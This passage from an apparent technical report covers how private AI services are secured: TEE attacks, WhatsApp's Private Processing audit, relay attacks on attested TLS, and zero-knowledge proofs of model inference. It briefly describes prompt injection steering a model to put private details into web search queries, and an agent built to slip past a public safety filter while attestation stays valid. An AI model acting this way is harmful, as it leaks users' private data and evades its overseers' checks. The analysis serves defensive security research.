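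Published flaws are arguably a sign of a maturing technology. Researchers can only report flaws in products they can examine, and a TEE with no published attacks may just be unstudied. Google's security teams examined AMD's security processor years before the current series and published their findings in *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022). AMD got fixes for Fabricked and Staleus to server makers months before either attack became public. Users are better off with this process than with flaws that only a dishonest host knows about.

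But the 2022 review already included an attack on the Reverse Map Table, the same table that RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior later corrupted. A maturing design should stop failing at the same point. The repeated failures at this table are stronger evidence against the design than the number of attacks, because more people are now looking for them and one research group found most of these. Each patch seems to have closed one route to the security processor but left the host in control of much of the network around it.

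XCA argues that more patches won't be enough. The network's settings are spread over dozens of components that affect one another, and the researchers think it is impossible to test or formally verify every combination at scale. They want chipmakers to redesign these networks on the assumption that the software configuring them may be hostile. AMD could presumably do some of this in firmware by locking more of the settings before the host's software starts, but a new design would only protect people whose memories are on new chips.

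Intel TDX doesn't rely on a separate security processor of this kind, so XCA says Staleus doesn't apply to it. A memory service could avoid Staleus by moving to Intel's processors, but it would then have to deal with the side channels that TDXRay uses.

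## WhatsApp Private Processing and the problem of relayed attestation

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses TEEs to run AI on people's private messages, for example to summarise a long group chat. When Meta (2025) announced the service, it promised that nobody else, including Meta and WhatsApp, would be able to access those messages. According to PPC Land, Private Processing also runs WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, which is for conversations with AI.

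The attacks on Intel and AMD processors broke the protected machine or spied on it. Private Processing raises a different problem. Even if the machine is sound, the user's phone must verify that it is connected to that machine, not just that such a machine exists.

### How a request reaches the model

Suppose someone has told their family about their epilepsy in a group chat, and a relative asks WhatsApp to summarise the unread messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how WhatsApp handles the request.

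The phone first gets an anonymous token, which proves that it belongs to a WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It then requests a connection through a relay run by Fastly, an outside company. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Meta's gateway receives the request and the token without the address, and picks a machine. An insider who has tampered with one machine therefore can't steer a particular person's messages to it. For some features, the phone connects directly after the gateway has picked a machine, and this can reveal its address to Meta. In those cases, Meta relies on random selection and strict limits on retries to prevent such steering.

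Next, the phone checks the machine. It sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The TEE creates a new public-private key pair and requests a signed attestation report from AMD's security processor, tied to both the public key and the nonce. The phone does the usual checks of the signature and firmware version, and also checks that the key and nonce match those of the connection.

The phone also has to check whether the code is acceptable. Because Meta updates the basic software about once a week, the phone looks for a recent signature from Cloudflare rather than comparing the hash with a single expected value. Cloudflare, another outside company, keeps a public log of the hashes that Meta registers. Every three hours, Meta publishes a separate list of versions it has withdrawn, and each copy expires after a day.

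The messages then go to a coordinating program inside an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine. It passes them to one or more models in other protected machines, which use Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta acknowledges that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other GPUs. Someone with the right equipment might be able to read data from either, although the packaging and high speeds make this difficult.

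After the phone receives the summary, the service keeps neither the messages nor the model's temporary working data. If the user asks a follow-up question, the phone sends the earlier conversation again.

Meta says Private Processing should preserve the level of privacy that end-to-end encryption provides, but concedes that it uses different technology with different guarantees. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) consider this difference important in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. End-to-end encryption relies mainly on mathematics, while Private Processing also depends on AMD, Nvidia, Fastly, Cloudflare and a large amount of Meta's own code.

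### What the auditors found

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine that code before the launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Several would have let an attacker read messages while the phone's attestation check still passed:

- The system loaded some settings after the hardware had computed the hash. A malicious insider could have used them to run extra code inside the TEE.
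- The hash didn't cover the tables in which the host describes the machine's hardware. A malicious host could have invented a device with access to protected memory.
- The app trusted the firmware version in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate, so outdated firmware could have passed as new.
- The report contained nothing from the current connection. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its report and keys on a fake server indefinitely.

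These flaws were in how Meta used the hardware, so messages would have been at risk even if the chip had worked perfectly. Trail of Bits expects other TEE services to repeat such mistakes, which is discouraging for small companies that build memory stores with far fewer engineers than Meta.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four before launch. It left eight less serious ones unfixed and gave its reasons for each. The app now takes the firmware version from AMD's certificate, and each attestation report includes the nonce from the current connection.

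The full audit report, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), also notes that attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines. Meta has since started recording the identities of its approved processors in the public log, much as Proof of Cloud would require. NCC Group (2025) also assessed the feature that summarises messages.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Adding the nonce stopped attackers from reusing old reports, but a fresh report can also mislead a phone. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues showed this for attested TLS, which adds an attestation report to TLS, the protocol behind most encrypted connections on the internet. They call the problem a relay attack in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, July 2026).

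In the simplest version, an attacker sits between the phone and a genuine TEE. The phone sends its nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the TEE. The TEE returns a fresh, correctly signed report containing that nonce, and the attacker passes the report to the phone. The report passes the phone's checks, so the phone sends the note about the epilepsy over an encrypted connection that ends at the attacker's computer. The attacker doesn't need to forge anything or break any encryption, because the nonce proves that the report is new but not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection.

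To rule this out, the protocol has to bind the report to the connection. Two parties that set up a TLS connection agree on secrets that nobody else knows. Sardar and colleagues require that, for every report *e* and all secrets *x* and *y*,

client accepts *e* with secret *x*, and server issues *e* with secret *y* ⟹ *x* = *y*.

In a relay attack, the phone shares *x* with the attacker while the attacker shares a different *y* with the TEE, so the condition fails.

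TLS produces its secrets in stages during the handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection. The two sides first agree on a shared secret, then use it to derive keys for the rest of the handshake and finally the keys that encrypt the user's data. Binding the attestation report to these final keys gives the strongest guarantee, which implies the guarantees from binding it to the shared secret or the handshake keys.

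Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, used ProVerif to test seven ways of binding a report during the handshake. ProVerif takes a precise description of a protocol and searches for ways an attacker who controls the network could break it. One ingredient used in these bindings, the early exporter, is a value that TLS derives from the client's first message.

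| What the report contains | Bound to the shared secret | Bound to the handshake keys | Bound to the keys for user data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | No | No | No |
| A separate attestation nonce | No | No | No |
| The early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| The server's public key | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | No | No | No |
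| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' own proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks, and even the researchers' own repair didn't reach the last column. Preventing these attacks is difficult because the TEE issues its report during the handshake, before the phone has authenticated the server and before the final keys exist. Sardar and colleagues conclude that such a report may never be enough without further assumptions.

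If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker just has to forward messages. The attack is much harder if the report contains the server's public key, because the attacker also needs the matching private key, which they might get through a bug or from a copy held outside the TEE. Sardar and colleagues analyze only the usual case, in which the server proves its identity but the client does not.

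### Whether WhatsApp is affected

The official vulnerability record is narrower than much of the press coverage. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. To exploit it, an attacker must be able to extract the connection's temporary private key. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

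Sardar and colleagues extend the finding to Meta. They place Private Processing in the first row of the table, where the report contains only the client's nonce. But according to Meta's October white paper, the report also covers the server's public key, and the phone checks that key against the connection. If the app works as Meta describes, simply forwarding the report would fail, because the attacker wouldn't have the private key.

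The attacker would have to extract that key from a genuine TEE while the phone was waiting, because the TEE makes a new key for each connection. Someone with that much access to a TEE could probably read the messages inside it anyway. Relaying would still make the break-in worse, because an insider who also controlled Meta's routing could use one compromised machine to intercept requests meant for other machines.

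Meta's threat model considers the theft of such a key but relies on the nonce to counter it. The nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old report, but not from relaying a new one. Meta doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the finding, and its white paper doesn't mention the CVE. The weakness looks real, but considerably less serious for WhatsApp users than the score of 7.5 suggests.

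Others responded more openly. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledged the attack and discussed the limits of the company's design. Edgeless Systems, which makes similar software, published a security advisory on 29 July. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had archived its own sample implementation a week earlier.

The IETF, the internet's main standards body, has a working group called SEAT for attestation over encrypted connections. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July. Two others that combine attestation during and after the handshake were still under discussion in late August, and Sardar and colleagues consider both vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the group is making formal verification part of its standards work.

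Sardar and colleagues want services to attest only after the handshake, when the final keys exist and the report can refer to them. Sardar has co-written such a proposal, so the recommendation isn't neutral. But the ProVerif models are public, and several members of the standards groups have reproduced the results. Trail of Bits independently recommends tying the report to a value derived from the handshake's messages.

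Newer designs suggest the problem can be solved. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), the client holds back its final handshake message and all user data until it has verified the attestation report. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a protocol for attesting the program on the client's side, and a formal check found no successful relay attack. A new memory service has little reason to copy the older approach.

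### What a valid attestation leaves open

Even a report from the right machine proves less than people may think. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explores this in a related setting, where the developer of an AI agent wants to prove that a public safety filter checked each answer, without revealing how the agent works. A TEE runs the filter and signs a report containing the filter's hash and a second hash, *d* = *H*(*x*, *r*), of the question *x* and the answer *r*.

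Jin and colleagues altered the filter's code, the report or the answer in 210 trials, and verification detected every change. Answers took 25–38% longer to generate than without a TEE, and each report added a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost about 18 times as much per hour, mainly because the TEE needed far more memory.

But the proof shows only that the filter ran. In a test by Jin and colleagues, the filter Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and design an agent that gets past it, while every report remains valid. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers against advertising the proof as evidence of safety. Attestation has the same limit when applied to a memory store's privacy rules, since a rule that shows the calendar app every medical note will pass as easily as a good one.

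The report also doesn't establish who can change the code. Meta can release a new version of Private Processing at any time, and phones will accept it once Cloudflare has signed the hash. Cloudflare's signature confirms that Meta registered the software at a certain time, not that anyone reviewed it. Meta also writes the app that does the checking. The log would make it hard to introduce harmful code without leaving evidence, but someone still has to inspect the log to find it.

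Meta logs the hashes of its models and system prompts (the standing instructions for a model) but keeps the contents private. Outsiders can see that a prompt has changed, but they can't read the new instructions for handling people's messages. Meta points out that these private parts contain no executable code, which rules out the worst abuses. In Jin and colleagues' system, the agent itself is hidden, and a bug in the public program could let it bypass the filter.

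An ordinary report doesn't show where the machine is either, which is why Meta's list of approved processors is useful.

Data can also leave the TEE through a route the code permits. When a question in Private Processing needs current information, the model writes a web search query, which goes in plain text to Meta's servers outside the TEE and then to a search company. A query such as "epilepsy lamotrigine driving job rules" would reveal the diagnosis, though Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to it. Users can see the queries and turn web search off. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries.

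Those limits leave plenty of room for personal facts, since the whole original note about the epilepsy is 86 characters long. In its threat model, Meta says that prompt injection can't expose data to outsiders because features built on Private Processing share nothing with anyone else. That is hard to reconcile with web search, and in the same document Meta gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries. A hidden instruction in a message could perhaps make the model put private details into a search, which would send them to Meta and the search company, though not necessarily to the attacker.

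Jin and colleagues' agent sent its requests to GPT-5.1, which ran outside the TEE. Attestation can show which AI company the code contacts, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that company.

### Who gets to inspect the code

A hash in a public log helps only if outsiders can obtain the software behind it. Meta releases its programs to "eligible researchers", typically within 90 days if the programs contain security fixes that aren't yet public. Researchers can't fully rebuild these programs from source code, according to Trail of Bits, so they have to study the finished software, which is slower. Users can also export a report of what their phone sent and which TEEs processed it, but this is off by default.

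More people can inspect Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software images of its production releases and offers a virtual environment for researchers to run them on a Mac. It also pays for reports of flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a path traversal flaw for which Apple paid an outside researcher $150,000. This type of bug can let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use.

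Google announced Private AI Compute, its equivalent of Private Processing for Gemini models, in November 2025. At launch, the main outside evidence for it was an assessment by NCC Group. Auditors can examine a system more deeply than volunteers inspecting a published image, because auditors see the source code and can question the engineers. But an audit covers the software only as it was on a certain date, and Meta's weekly updates show how quickly it can become outdated. Ideally, a memory service should have both audits and published images, especially as a small service may not attract many volunteers.

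### When the service has to remember

Private Processing avoids many of the difficulties of AI memory, including deletion, because it doesn't store messages. Someone who breaks into a machine can read the messages it is processing but won't find an archive of earlier ones. If Meta discovers a fault, it can withdraw the software within about a day and has no stored messages left to protect.

A memory service could work in a similar way. The phone would store the memory, find the few lines relevant to a question and send them to the TEE, which would discard them after answering. One person's memory is usually small enough for a phone to search quickly, but the user would still have to back it up and sync it across devices. Having a large model reorganise the memory would be more awkward, because the phone would have to send much of it at once.

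Storing the memory on the server would avoid this, but it would weaken the anonymity that Private Processing depends on. A service that keeps no data between requests doesn't need to link them to the same person, but one that stores memory needs a lasting identifier to find each person's record. Even if that identifier is a random number, an insider could see when the record is in use and target it.

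The damage from a break-in also grows. Suppose a service has 1,000 machines and picks one at random for each request, and an attacker controls one of them for a year. Someone who makes ten requests a day makes 3,650 in that time. On average, fewer than four of them reach the bad machine. If each request exposes only a question and a few relevant lines, the attacker learns a little about that person. If the machine unlocks the person's entire memory for each request, a single visit is enough to expose everything, and the chance of at least one visit is

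1 − 0.999^3,650 ≈ 97%.

A relay attack would become more serious for the same reason. Against a service without storage, the attacker captures what the phone sends over that connection. If the phone also sends the key to a stored memory, an attacker who can also get the encrypted files could decrypt years of records.

TikTok's Private Verifiable Compute, an open-source system released in December 2025, combines TEEs with persistent storage. Sun and Guzzo describe private storage encrypted under a key that the user controls. The privacy of any such design depends heavily on when the TEE receives the key. If the phone sends the key for each session and the TEE deletes it afterwards, new software can't open the memory until the phone has checked that software's attestation. But the service then can't tidy up or summarise the memory while the phone is offline. If the TEE keeps the key, it can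 work at any time, but the old software has to pass the key to each new version, so an unsafe update could expose the user's past memories.

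## Proving that a language model answered correctly: zkLLM and its successors

Remote attestation is only useful to people who trust the chip that signs the report, and researchers have repeatedly stolen signing keys or forged reports. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't need a trusted chip. An AI service could use one to prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, and attaching a device to the memory bus wouldn't help anyone forge the proof.

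These proofs have become much faster since 2024 and now work for a model with 400 billion parameters. But they do almost nothing to keep AI memory private, because the service has to read the memory to make the proof.

### From an answer to a set of equations

A proof has to cover all the arithmetic a language model does to answer a question. The model turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Each of its layers multiplies these lists by large tables of weights and applies a few other functions. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score and uses the scores to pick the next token.

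The service first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Every later proof refers to that commitment, so the service can't quietly switch to a cheaper model. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and check that it matches the promised model.

The arithmetic then has to be exact. Models normally use decimals that the computer rounds as it goes, and the rounding can vary with the software and the number of prompts processed together. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a prover from the company MoonMath.ai, therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This changes the model slightly. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the new version preferred the same next token as the original at 86% of positions in a test text. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard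 tests of knowledge and maths. The service also has to use the whole-number version to produce its answers, or the proof will be about a different calculation.

Finally, the prover does this arithmetic in a finite field, which means replacing every result with its remainder after division by a prime number *p*. If *p* is 101, then 60 + 60 = 19. This makes random checks reliable. Two different simple formulas can agree at only a few of the *p* possible values, so testing them at a random value almost always reveals that they differ.

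The remainders also create a risk. With *p* = 101, a dishonest service could pass off 120 as 19, since both leave the same remainder. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and also proves that the numbers in each equation do not exceed the prime.

### Checking a product without redoing it

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose *A* holds numbers computed from the prompt, *W* holds weights, and the service claims that their product is *C*:

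| | *A* | *W* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Second row | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The first number in *C* is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the others follow the same pattern. To check them all at once, the verifier picks two random numbers, such as *r* = (10, 3), and tests whether

*A*(*Wr*) = *Cr*.

On the left, *Wr* is (5 × 10 + 6 × 3, 7 × 10 + 8 × 3) = (68, 94). Multiplying *A* by that gives (256, 580), which leaves remainders (54, 75) when divided by *p* = 101. On the right, *Cr* is also (54, 75), so the product passes the check.

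If the service had claimed 51 instead of 50, the right-hand side would be (54, 78) and the check would fail. That error would go unnoticed only if the second random number were 0, which has a probability of 1 in 101. Any false product passes with probability at most 1/*p*. The service must commit to *C* before it knows *r*, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out.

For matrices this small, the check takes more multiplications (12) than the product itself (eight). But for two matrices with *n* rows and columns, the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications and the check takes 3*n*². With *n* = 5,120, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary method takes 134 billion multiplications, about 1,700 times as many as the check's 79 million.

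A user's phone doesn't have the weights, though, so it can't compute *Wr*. Most provers solve this with the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point. The phone picks a second pair of random numbers, *s* = (2, 5), and uses it to combine the rows of *A* into (17, 24). The whole product then comes down to one claim:

17 × 68 + 24 × 94 = 79 (remainder after division by 101).

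The service sends a formula that should equal the first term at *t* = 0 and the second at *t* = 1. Here the formula is *f*(*t*) = (17 + 7*t*)(68 + 26*t*), which multiplies out to 45 + 9*t* + 81*t*² modulo 101, the form the service sends. The phone checks that *f*(0) + *f*(1) = 45 + 34 = 79, then picks a random *t*, such as 4, and computes *f*(4) = 64.

Only the product 45 × 71 is left to check, and it also has the remainder 64. The 45 is a random mixture of the numbers in *A*, and the 71 is a random mixture of the weights. The service proves that the 71 matches its published commitment to the weights. It proves the 45 in the same way or traces it back to the previous layer. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 5,120 terms takes 13 rounds.

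The service's software derives the random numbers for each round by hashing everything in the proof up to that point, so the phone and the service don't have to exchange messages every round. The phone repeats the hashing when it checks the finished file.

### The steps that aren't multiplication

Models also use functions that addition and multiplication can't express exactly. The most important is softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It needs exponentials, which finite fields don't have.

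Provers usually handle these functions with a public table. A small one for *e*^(−*x*), in thousandths, would contain the pairs (0, 1000), (1, 368) and (2, 135). The service then has to show that every pair it used appears in the table. In Sable's method, each pair becomes a single number and the proof shows that

Σ 1/(*Z* − *a*) = Σ *m*(*v*)/(*Z* − *v*)

for a random *Z*. The left side adds up all the values *a* that the service used. The right side adds up all the values *v* in the table, each multiplied by *m*(*v*), the number of times the service used it. If a value isn't in the table, nothing on the right can match its term, and the two sides will almost certainly differ.

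In a finite field, however, *p* copies of the same false value would add up to zero on the left side. A text of 4,096 tokens needs 108 billion table lookups, about 50 times *p*, so Solberg splits them into 103 groups with fewer than *p* lookups each.

Softmax can be the slowest part of a proof, because the model compares each token with the earlier ones. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a company trained a model, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for texts of 512 tokens.

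### zkLLM and the provers that followed

Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM in 2024. According to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), it was the first system to apply zero-knowledge proofs to language models with tens of billions of parameters. It combined the sum-check protocol with lookup tables and a special method for softmax. Solberg says it handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes under 15 minutes to prove each inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Meta's Llama 2 7B. Proving one pass through the model took 388 seconds, and the resulting proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check.

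Progress in 2025 was mostly on small models or parts of large ones. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, covered GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Solberg reports a proving time of about 22 seconds without a graphics chip. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapted the much larger DeepSeek-V3 but timed only some of its components. The company Lagrange advertises that its *DeepProve* produces proofs "up to 1000x faster" than existing systems, but the figure means little without the model and competitor used in the comparison. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work. Its proofs are about 7 kilobytes per layer, but that figure is for models less than a sixth as wide as Qwen2.5-32B.

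Two systems from November 2026 are much more capable. FlashProve comes from Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Its developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds of computing for the same number. Sable followed later in the month.

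| | zkLLM | FlashProve (company figures) | Sable (company figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Hardware | Graphics chip | One Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving time | 388 seconds per pass | 9 milliseconds per token | 23 milliseconds per token |
| Longest text tested | – | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 0.18 MB | 19 MB | 141 MB |
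| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

(Sable's proof size and times are for a text of 4,096 tokens.)

The newer systems are faster, but their proofs are larger. Sable uses numbers that fit in 32 bits, while those in zkLLM are about eight times as long and much slower to multiply. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40–64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token. But the user has to download 141 megabytes to check one answer, which is a lot for a phone.

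FlashProve reaches nine milliseconds per token only when it proves 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 17 tokens per second for a single request, so a full request of 1,024 tokens takes about a minute. The prover processes the whole text, but Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, writes that by default each proof checks only the one token that follows it. For anyone who wants a whole answer checked, an optional setting covers the complete reply but applies a looser test to each token.

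The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that the software is free of errors. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match.

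### The cost of one private answer

Suppose the user with epilepsy asks whether to take the driving job. The assistant reads 2,000 tokens of memory, roughly 1,500 English words, and writes an answer of 300 tokens. FlashProve can't handle a text that long, so Sable's figures are the best available. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The service runs Qwen2.5-32B on one RTX PRO 6000, as in Solberg's tests.
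- The 2,000 tokens include the question and any instructions, so the proof covers 2,300 tokens in all.
- The service makes one proof for one user, after it has finished the answer.
- The commitment to the weights already exists, and the prover has recently made another proof, since the first one after a restart is slower.
- Proving time consists of a fixed part and a part that grows evenly with the number of tokens.

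Sable took 92.5 seconds for one text of 4,096 tokens and 253.1 seconds for four of them in a single proof. If *F* is the fixed part and *c* the time per token, then

*F* + 4,096*c* = 92.5 and *F* + 16,384*c* = 253.1.

This gives *c* ≈ 0.0131 seconds and *F* ≈ 39 seconds, so the proof would take 39 + 2,300 × 0.0131, or about 69 seconds. Multiplying 2,300 by the average of 22.6 milliseconds per token gives 52 seconds, which is probably too low because some of the work takes the same time however short the text is.

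Without a proof, Solberg's software takes 1.3 seconds to read about 4,080 tokens and start answering, then 37.4 milliseconds for each further token. At those rates, it would need about 0.6 seconds to read the memory and 11.2 seconds to write the answer, or roughly 12 seconds in total. The proof takes nearly six times as long as the answer. A user could read the answer straight away and get the proof a minute later.

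The comparison is less favourable for the operator, because writing an answer for one person leaves most of a graphics chip's capacity free for other people's requests, whereas proving uses nearly all of it. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much computing as a busy server for the same work. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, in tests with answers of only 16 tokens.

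At Solberg's price of $2.50 an hour for the chip, 69 seconds cost about 5 cents. Someone who asked 20 such questions a day would add about $29 a month to the service's costs, more than many people pay for an AI subscription. Proving only a random sample of answers would cost far less, but it would work only if the service couldn't tell in advance which answers the user would check.

### The service still reads everything

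When an AI service proves its own answers, the service is the prover and the user is the verifier, so the proof protects the secrecy of the company's weights. The service can still read the user's memory, because it needs the unencrypted text both to answer and to make the proof. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking commercial AI services, assumes in its threat model that the provider "holds all weights, keys and user data".

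Proving an answer can even increase the exposure of the user's data. To prove a text of 4,096 tokens, Sable commits to about 117 billion numbers. About 34 billion are weights, and most of the rest are intermediate results computed from the text. In Song's design, the service records such results while the model answers and makes the proof later in the background, so it has to keep the user's text, or data derived from it, for longer than the answer requires. WhatsApp's Private Processing, by contrast, discards messages once the answer is ready.

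Other people may also see a user's memory. Sable's proofs reveal parts of the calculation to whoever checks them. Sable can prove several texts together at a lower cost per text, but Solberg warns that combining different customers' requests would leak their prompts to one another. A private memory service would therefore have to give up that saving.

A user who shows a proof to someone else may also have to reveal the conversation, even if the proof itself reveals nothing extra. Suppose the assistant gave the user dangerous advice about lamotrigine, and the user wanted an independent expert to confirm which model wrote it. The expert would need the question and the answer as well as the proof. FlashProve-Next verifiers also need the request and the visible response. A different system could let the user show the expert only a commitment to the prompt. That would keep the diagnosis from the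 expert, but the service would still have seen it.

The privacy would protect the user if the user's own device made the proof. For a large language model, this is impractical. It is also pointless, because a device powerful enough to prove the answer could run the model locally, so no service would need to see the memory. Phones can prove much simpler statements, such as a person's age.

### Why no proof can rule out a copy

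The service can't prove to the user that it deleted the memory afterwards, however much the mathematics improves.

Suppose two services receive the same note about the epilepsy. Both run the promised model and generate the proof in the same way, but the second also saves the note to another disk. Saving the note doesn't change the calculation, so the second service can send the same proof as the first, and a verifier who would accept it from the first must also accept it from the second.

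The service could prove that it had carried out a deletion procedure, such as overwriting a stored file with zeros, but the proof would cover only that file. To prove that no copies remain, the service would have to account for every disk, backup and employee's laptop that the data could have reached, and it could always leave one out.

A TEE does somewhat better here, because attestation can show that the program handling the note contains no instruction to save it elsewhere. That evidence depends on the security of the hardware, which attacks such as TEE.fail and Staleus have broken.

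### Where these proofs are useful

These proofs are mainly used to catch a service that runs a different model from the one it promised. Qu, Sun and colleagues built zkGPT because companies may save money by using smaller models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also gives as reasons companies that route requests between models and attackers who tamper with answers on the way. A weaker model could misread a dose or miss an interaction between two medicines, and the user might not notice from the text.

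Proofs could also help keep the memory accurate. When a model summarizes conversations, a proof can show that the promised model wrote the summary from the given text and that nobody altered a detail, such as a medication dose, in between. But the proof will still be valid if the model misunderstood the conversation.

The model also has to receive the right text. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems prove only the model's calculation for a single answer, not the work of the outside tools that supply it with information. A memory search is one such tool. A service could leave out the line about epilepsy, run the right model on the rest and give the user a bad answer with a valid proof.

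Sable makes that easier to notice because the user can check the proof only with the complete prompt, including any instructions and memories the service added. If the service hides some of the text, the check fails. Song's design instead lets companies keep their instructions and other inserted text secret, since few commercial services want to publish them. Sable's approach is better for someone who wants to know what an assistant remembers about them.

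The proofs can hide a company's weights from its users, but only if the system was built to hide them. Sable wasn't, and each of its proofs reveals a few random pieces of data about the weights. Solberg estimates that someone could reconstruct the entire model after about 19,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights. A single commitment takes 39 minutes to make and lasts for about 16 million requests.

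Services that don't need a complete proof can use less demanding methods, such as Song's design, which checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation and works with a model's ordinary decimals. If half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is 1 in 2^105. Even a service that secretly made 2^64 attempts and sent only the best one would have about a 1 in 2^41 chance of passing. But at this setting, a service could skip just under half of the work without being caught. Song accepts this because switching to a cheaper model makes practically the whole calculation wrong.

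Spot-checks aren't yet as fast as one would expect. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to make a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth the size of the one Solberg used. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method that follows a path through the network and reveals the values along it. Its commitment takes 6 milliseconds and the user's check takes 12. But the proof includes some of the weights, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

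TEEs provide similar evidence with far less computation. In tests by Jin and colleagues, checking an attestation report took 5 milliseconds. But a proof doesn't rely on a hardware key that an attacker could steal. A service could use both by running the model and the prover inside a TEE. If someone broke the TEE, the user's memory would be exposed, but the attacker still couldn't forge a proof for a different model.

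### Computing on data the service can't read

Two other cryptographic methods do hide the prompt from the service. With fully homomorphic encryption, the user's phone encrypts the question and the memory, and the service computes on the encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the phone has the key. In principle, this is what a private AI memory needs.

Secure multi-party computation instead splits the data between several servers. For example, the phone could share the number 42 by sending 77 to one server and 66 to another. Each number looks random by itself, but they add up to 143, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 101, a divisor agreed in advance. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token. The user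 also has to trust the servers' operators not to combine their shares, so renting all the servers from the same company would be a poor idea.

Both methods are still too slow for everyday use with large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes the overhead of each as significant and attributes much of the delay in multi-party computation to communication. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring TEEs, puts the slowdown of BumbleBee, a multi-party system, at several hundred times for large models. At 300 times, the 12-second answer about the driving job would take an hour. Even pessimistic estimates of the slowdown from TEEs on graphics chips are far smaller.

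Hiding the prompt doesn't show that the service used the right model, so a user who wants both guarantees has to accept the overhead of both. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that aims to provide them together. It is meant for people who can't run a large open model on their own devices and don't want to let a server read their questions. The protocol relies on public weights, so it wouldn't work with a commercial model whose weights are secret.

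## Proving one fact about a person: the age check in Google Wallet

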